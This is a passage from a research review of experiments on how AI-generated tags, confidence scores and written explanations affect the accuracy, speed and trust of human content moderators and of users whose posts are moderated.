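Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 points, a large gain for such a simple display, but slowed people down by about six seconds per post. If accuracy matters as much as speed, this slowdown is minor, since people spent about 42 seconds per correct decision with intent tags and 40 without help. Group tags slowed people down slightly more and barely improved accuracy, which makes sense because mentioning a group isn't hateful in itself.

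The classifier judged 70% of the posts correctly, and people shown intent tags did nine percentage points better. So out of every 100 posts, they must have correctly judged at least nine that the classifier got wrong. But the published results don't separate the posts the classifier got right from those it got wrong, so it isn't clear whether the tags helped people catch its errors or mainly led them to accept its correct verdicts.

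Random tags wasted time but hardly reduced accuracy, and participants rated them as much less helpful than real ones. This is only partly reassuring, because random tags often fall on irrelevant words, where they obviously make no sense, whereas a real classifier's mistakes tend to involve words that look offensive.

Participants couldn't tell real confidence scores from random ones. A number gives people nothing to compare with the post, so a moderator who sees "0.9" next to what looks like a harmless joke can't tell whether the classifier is badly calibrated or has detected something the moderator missed. Accuracy was slightly higher with real scores (71%) than with random ones (67%), but if the judgements were spread evenly across the seven settings, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

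### Early tests of written explanations

Written explanations had produced mixed results two years earlier. *BiasX* (2023) tested whether people judge posts better after reading which group a post targets and what stereotype it implies. For harmless posts, the explanation instead gave a reason to allow them, such as that the post swears but expresses no prejudice. The researchers assigned 454 crowdworkers to see no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or one the researchers had written.

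Everyone judged the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten toxic ones that a classifier had missed, and ten harmless ones that it had wrongly called toxic. The researchers' own explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the hard toxic posts, 7.7 on the hard harmless ones and 4.7 overall. GPT-3.5's were less reliable:

| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations that were correct | Participants' accuracy with them | Accuracy with the researchers' explanations |
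|---|---|---|---|
| Hard toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

The paper reports a gain of 2.4 points from GPT-3.5's explanations on hard toxic posts, but the table, which merges participants' four possible decisions into two, suggests roughly no gain. The average combines large gains on some posts with large losses on others. On a post with a veiled stereotype about transgender people, GPT-3.5's correct explanation raised the share of right answers by about 20 points. On another toxic post, GPT-3.5 wrote that the content was harmless, and only 39.8% of participants who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none.

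Participants could also ignore a correct explanation. The researchers' explanations were always right, yet people got more than a third of the hard toxic posts "wrong". Some may have disagreed less than this suggests, because they could choose to show the post with a warning, which counts as judging it harmless in the table.

Both kinds of full explanation added four to five seconds per post. Showing only the name of the group added about four seconds, though the name was just a word or two. Of the people who saw only the name, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. Apparently, people who saw only the name spent the extra time working out why the group mattered. This fits Carvallo and colleagues' later finding that group tags slow people down without helping much.

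Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested a harder case. They had GPT-3 argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it wasn't, for each of 100 tweets from HateXplain. Altogether, 2,400 crowdworkers took part, and three different people rated each combination of tweet and explanation. These are the average ratings of how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5, with GPT-3's shorter explanations:

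| Original label | No explanation | Argument that it's hateful | Argument that it isn't | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

One-sided arguments moved ratings in the direction argued, except for arguments that hateful tweets were hateful, which people already thought. One tweet told someone to ban the Nazis before worrying about what its writer posts. Without an explanation, two of three raters considered it harmless. With a GPT-3-generated argument that the tweet downplayed Nazi ideology, two of three considered it hateful.

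Wang and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if its majority label differed from the one that other people had given it without an explanation. Some labels would have changed anyway, because each majority came from three raters and HateXplain's own annotators had disagreed on half of the 100 tweets. The shifts in the averages are stronger evidence that the explanations persuaded people.

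People did show some judgement, rating the arguments that hateful tweets were harmless as the least persuasive, at 2.33 out of 5. Their average ratings barely changed when they saw both arguments side by side. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides also led to fewer changed labels than short ones.

But the longer pairs averaged 173 words, which most people take around 45 seconds to read. Of the 300 people who received them, 69 rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. When the researchers excluded these ratings, even fewer labels changed. A volunteer clearing a queue at four seconds per item would read perhaps the first fifteen words, which all come from one side of the argument.

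### Catching errors with arguments for both sides

GPT-3 is long out of date, and there appears to be no published repeat of either 2023 study with current models and professional moderators. The closest recent test is by Sekwenz and colleagues, who recruited 450 ordinary users online in Germany and asked them to report illegal posts on an imitation social network. For each illegal post, participants had to choose the German legal provision it broke. The cases covered hate speech, incitement, banned symbols and drug sales.

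A third of the participants had no help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Everyone who had help judged two illegal posts, one that the AI got right and one that it got wrong. For the post it got wrong, the display with several provisions gave the strongest support to an incorrect one, so participants still had to recognize a bad argument.

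| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

The balanced display had a large advantage when the AI was wrong. The difference when it was right could be chance. Taking the figures as they stand, the single suggestion would produce more correct choices overall only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time:

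$$0.867p+0.460(1-p)>0.820p+0.740(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>0.856$$

Few harassment classifiers are likely to reach that on the cases they send to a person, since platforms tend to handle the easy ones automatically. However, the balanced display took half a minute longer, and a decision that takes more than three minutes is very unlike ordinary moderation.

People were most easily misled when the AI wrongly suggested a closely related provision, such as incitement for a hate speech post, and were better at rejecting an irrelevant one. The balanced display helped most with the closely related provisions. Similarly, a moderator would find it much harder to reject an explanation that labels a heated argument between equals as bullying than one that labels a recipe as a threat.

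Participants' written reasons were no better with balanced arguments than without help. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 91.7% of people with balanced arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of people with a single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded participants who had reported harmless posts, so their results concern choosing the right rule for a bad post. The results don't show whether balanced arguments would protect someone whose harmless joke a classifier had flagged.

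Studies outside moderation have found a similar problem with one-sided explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and accuracy didn't improve. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles and could revise their answers after seeing GPT's. They changed 19.89% of their decisions after a detailed explanation and 7.53% after a brief one. Some of these changes moved away from the reference label, so a more detailed explanation can lead people to make more errors when the model is wrong.

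*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested possible remedies. Participants answered factual questions with help from a language model, and the researchers varied whether its answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or sources. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

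In moderation, the equivalent of a source would be a link to the earlier messages mentioned in an explanation. If a model writes that the sender has insulted the recipient three times, the moderator could open those three messages. The finding about contradictions also suggests a drawback to polished explanations, such as those produced by Nghiem and colleagues' SMARTER method. It trains models to write explanations that agree with their labels, which removes contradictions that might have warned a reader.

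### Disputes between unequal parties

Bullying involves an imbalance of power, and a moderator may side with the more powerful person without noticing. The closest experiment on this, *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), used real disputes between consumers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review site for restaurants and other services. Fifty participants, nearly all long-time users of such sites, each read 70 disputes and decided which side they supported.

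For each dispute, the researchers prepared an original version and versions with one change to one side's statement, such as adding "This is the platform's rule" or an empty web link. The facts of the dispute stayed the same, so any shift in support was presumably due to the added detail.

Half the participants also saw a suggested verdict with reasons. The researchers told them it came from an AI, but had compiled it from the votes and comments of the site's crowd moderators. This kept the quality of the suggestions steady and let the researchers test how people respond to good advice they believe is from an AI.

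Without suggestions, five changes increased support for the merchant: citing a rule, threatening consequences, offering or demanding compensation, using technical terms, and adding irrelevant text. The merchant often benefited regardless of which side's statement had changed. One participant considered a consumer's threat emotional but a merchant's threat normal or official.

With the suggestions, four of these biases shrank, and the one from technical terms was no longer significant. For statements with threats, support for the consumer was 12.1 percentage points higher than in the group without suggestions. Participants said the suggestions drew their attention back to the actual disagreement.

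However, the bias from citing a rule grew, and support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher than in the group without suggestions. The empty links also began to have a significant effect, again favouring the merchant overall. One participant trusted the links because of "the verification by AI", although they led nowhere and nobody had verified anything. People can evidently assume that an AI has made checks that its explanation doesn't mention.

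The wording of the reasons also mattered. Reasons against one side's position shifted support towards the consumer, while reasons in favour of a side and mixed reasons had no significant effect. Participants complained that the mixed reasons contained too much information. Copying Sekwenz and colleagues' balanced display risks the same problem, since arguments for both sides help only if people can take them in.

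A school could face a similar problem. A popular pupil who knows the rules might write that "banter isn't against the code of conduct", and a teacher might give this more weight if an AI's suggestion also refers to the code. But a business's power over its customers differs from a group's power over one pupil. The experiment also measured shifts in support, not whether decisions were correct, and it didn't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the reasons.

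### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree about both speed and accuracy, and differences in their design explain much of this:

| Study | Participants | Source of the explanations | How often they were wrong | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 professional moderators | Human annotators | 20%, on purpose | No significant change |
| Carvallo and colleagues | 100 crowdworkers | Model trained on GPT-4o's tags | Unknown; the classifier erred on 30% of posts | 67% to 79% |
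| *BiasX*, expert version | Crowdworkers | The researchers | 0% | Up 4.7 points |
| *BiasX*, model version | Crowdworkers | GPT-3.5 | 17% | Mixed |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,400 crowdworkers | GPT-3, told which side to argue | One of every two arguments | About 20% of labels changed |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 450 ordinary users | AI suggestions with planted errors | 50% | Depended on the display |

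Participants' experience probably explains the results on speed. A professional who knows the rules can use a tag to find the important part of a post, which saves a second. A crowdworker who doesn't know them uses the tag to think about what the post implies, which takes longer but leads to more correct answers. Crowdworkers also have more room to improve, since those in Carvallo and colleagues' study got only 67% of posts right without help. Volunteer moderators and teachers might fall in between, since they may know the community well but have little training in the policy.

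The kinds of mistake an explanation contains depend on who wrote it. Calabrese and colleagues edited their false tags by hand to make them believable, but a tag can only point to words that are in the post. A language model's paragraph can add an implication or a motive. Such text is prone to exaggeration, which readers will only notice if they know the subject. This may be why tags misled professionals so little while GPT-3's arguments moved crowdworkers' ratings.

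Frequent wrong explanations give people more chances to be misled, but they can also teach people to be careful, as long as people notice the mistakes. The Snapchat moderators saw 800 posts with tags and had time to learn that the tags were sometimes false, whereas Sekwenz and colleagues' participants had help with just two illegal posts. Moderators who work with a system that is right 99% of the time might stop checking it, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

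The experiments in the table all used single posts, mostly hate speech or other toxic text about groups. A moderator can check an explanation of such a post against the words on the screen. An explanation of "you whale" that mentions 19 earlier messages could help far more than any tag in these experiments, or mislead far more if the model miscounted. Measuring either effect would require an experiment with whole sessions.

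### Trust among the people moderated

Platforms also give explanations to people whose posts they remove. Experiments on these explanations mostly measure whether people consider a decision fair or trustworthy. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 people saw posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts and were told that an AI, a person or both had classified the posts. Some were also told how the classification worked, and others could suggest changes to it.

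Overall, participants trusted AI as much as human moderators, but their trust depended on what they associated with AI when they learned it was involved. Trust may rise if people think of machines as impartial and fall if they think of them as unable to understand people. Letting users give feedback to the algorithm increased their trust by giving them a sense of control. A feedback button would presumably have some of that effect even if the platform ignored the feedback.

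Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, tested explanations for hate speech removals with 478 people. Whether the decision came from an AI, a person or both together did not affect how trustworthy people found it or whether they accepted it. When given an explanation, however, people found joint decisions by humans and AI more trustworthy than decisions by humans alone, and this made them more willing to accept the removal. Because this effect was significant when the hate speech targeted Muslims but not when it targeted gay people, it is weak evidence that explanations build trust in general.

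The kind of explanation matters to users, as it did to Snapchat's moderators. In *Common sense or censorship*, 2,870 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal evaluated the removal of profanity or hate speech. They received either no explanation, a link to the community guidelines, or a specific reason. The link made people trust the decision less and see the outcome as less fair. Users who follow the link have to work out which of many rules applies, much as Snapchat's moderators had to find the violation themselves when shown the policy text. Participants also saw algorithmic moderation as more transparent than human moderation, especially when they got no explanation. People can therefore consider a system transparent without learning anything about how it reached its decision.

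Trust is justified only if it's higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones, and an explanation that makes all decisions seem more acceptable doesn't achieve that. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 jokes, and 20 of the people who wrote them appeal and win. If every removal notice had included a convincing reason, perhaps only 10 would have appealed. The platform would have made just as many mistakes, but if it measured errors by the number of decisions it reversed, its error rate would look half as high.
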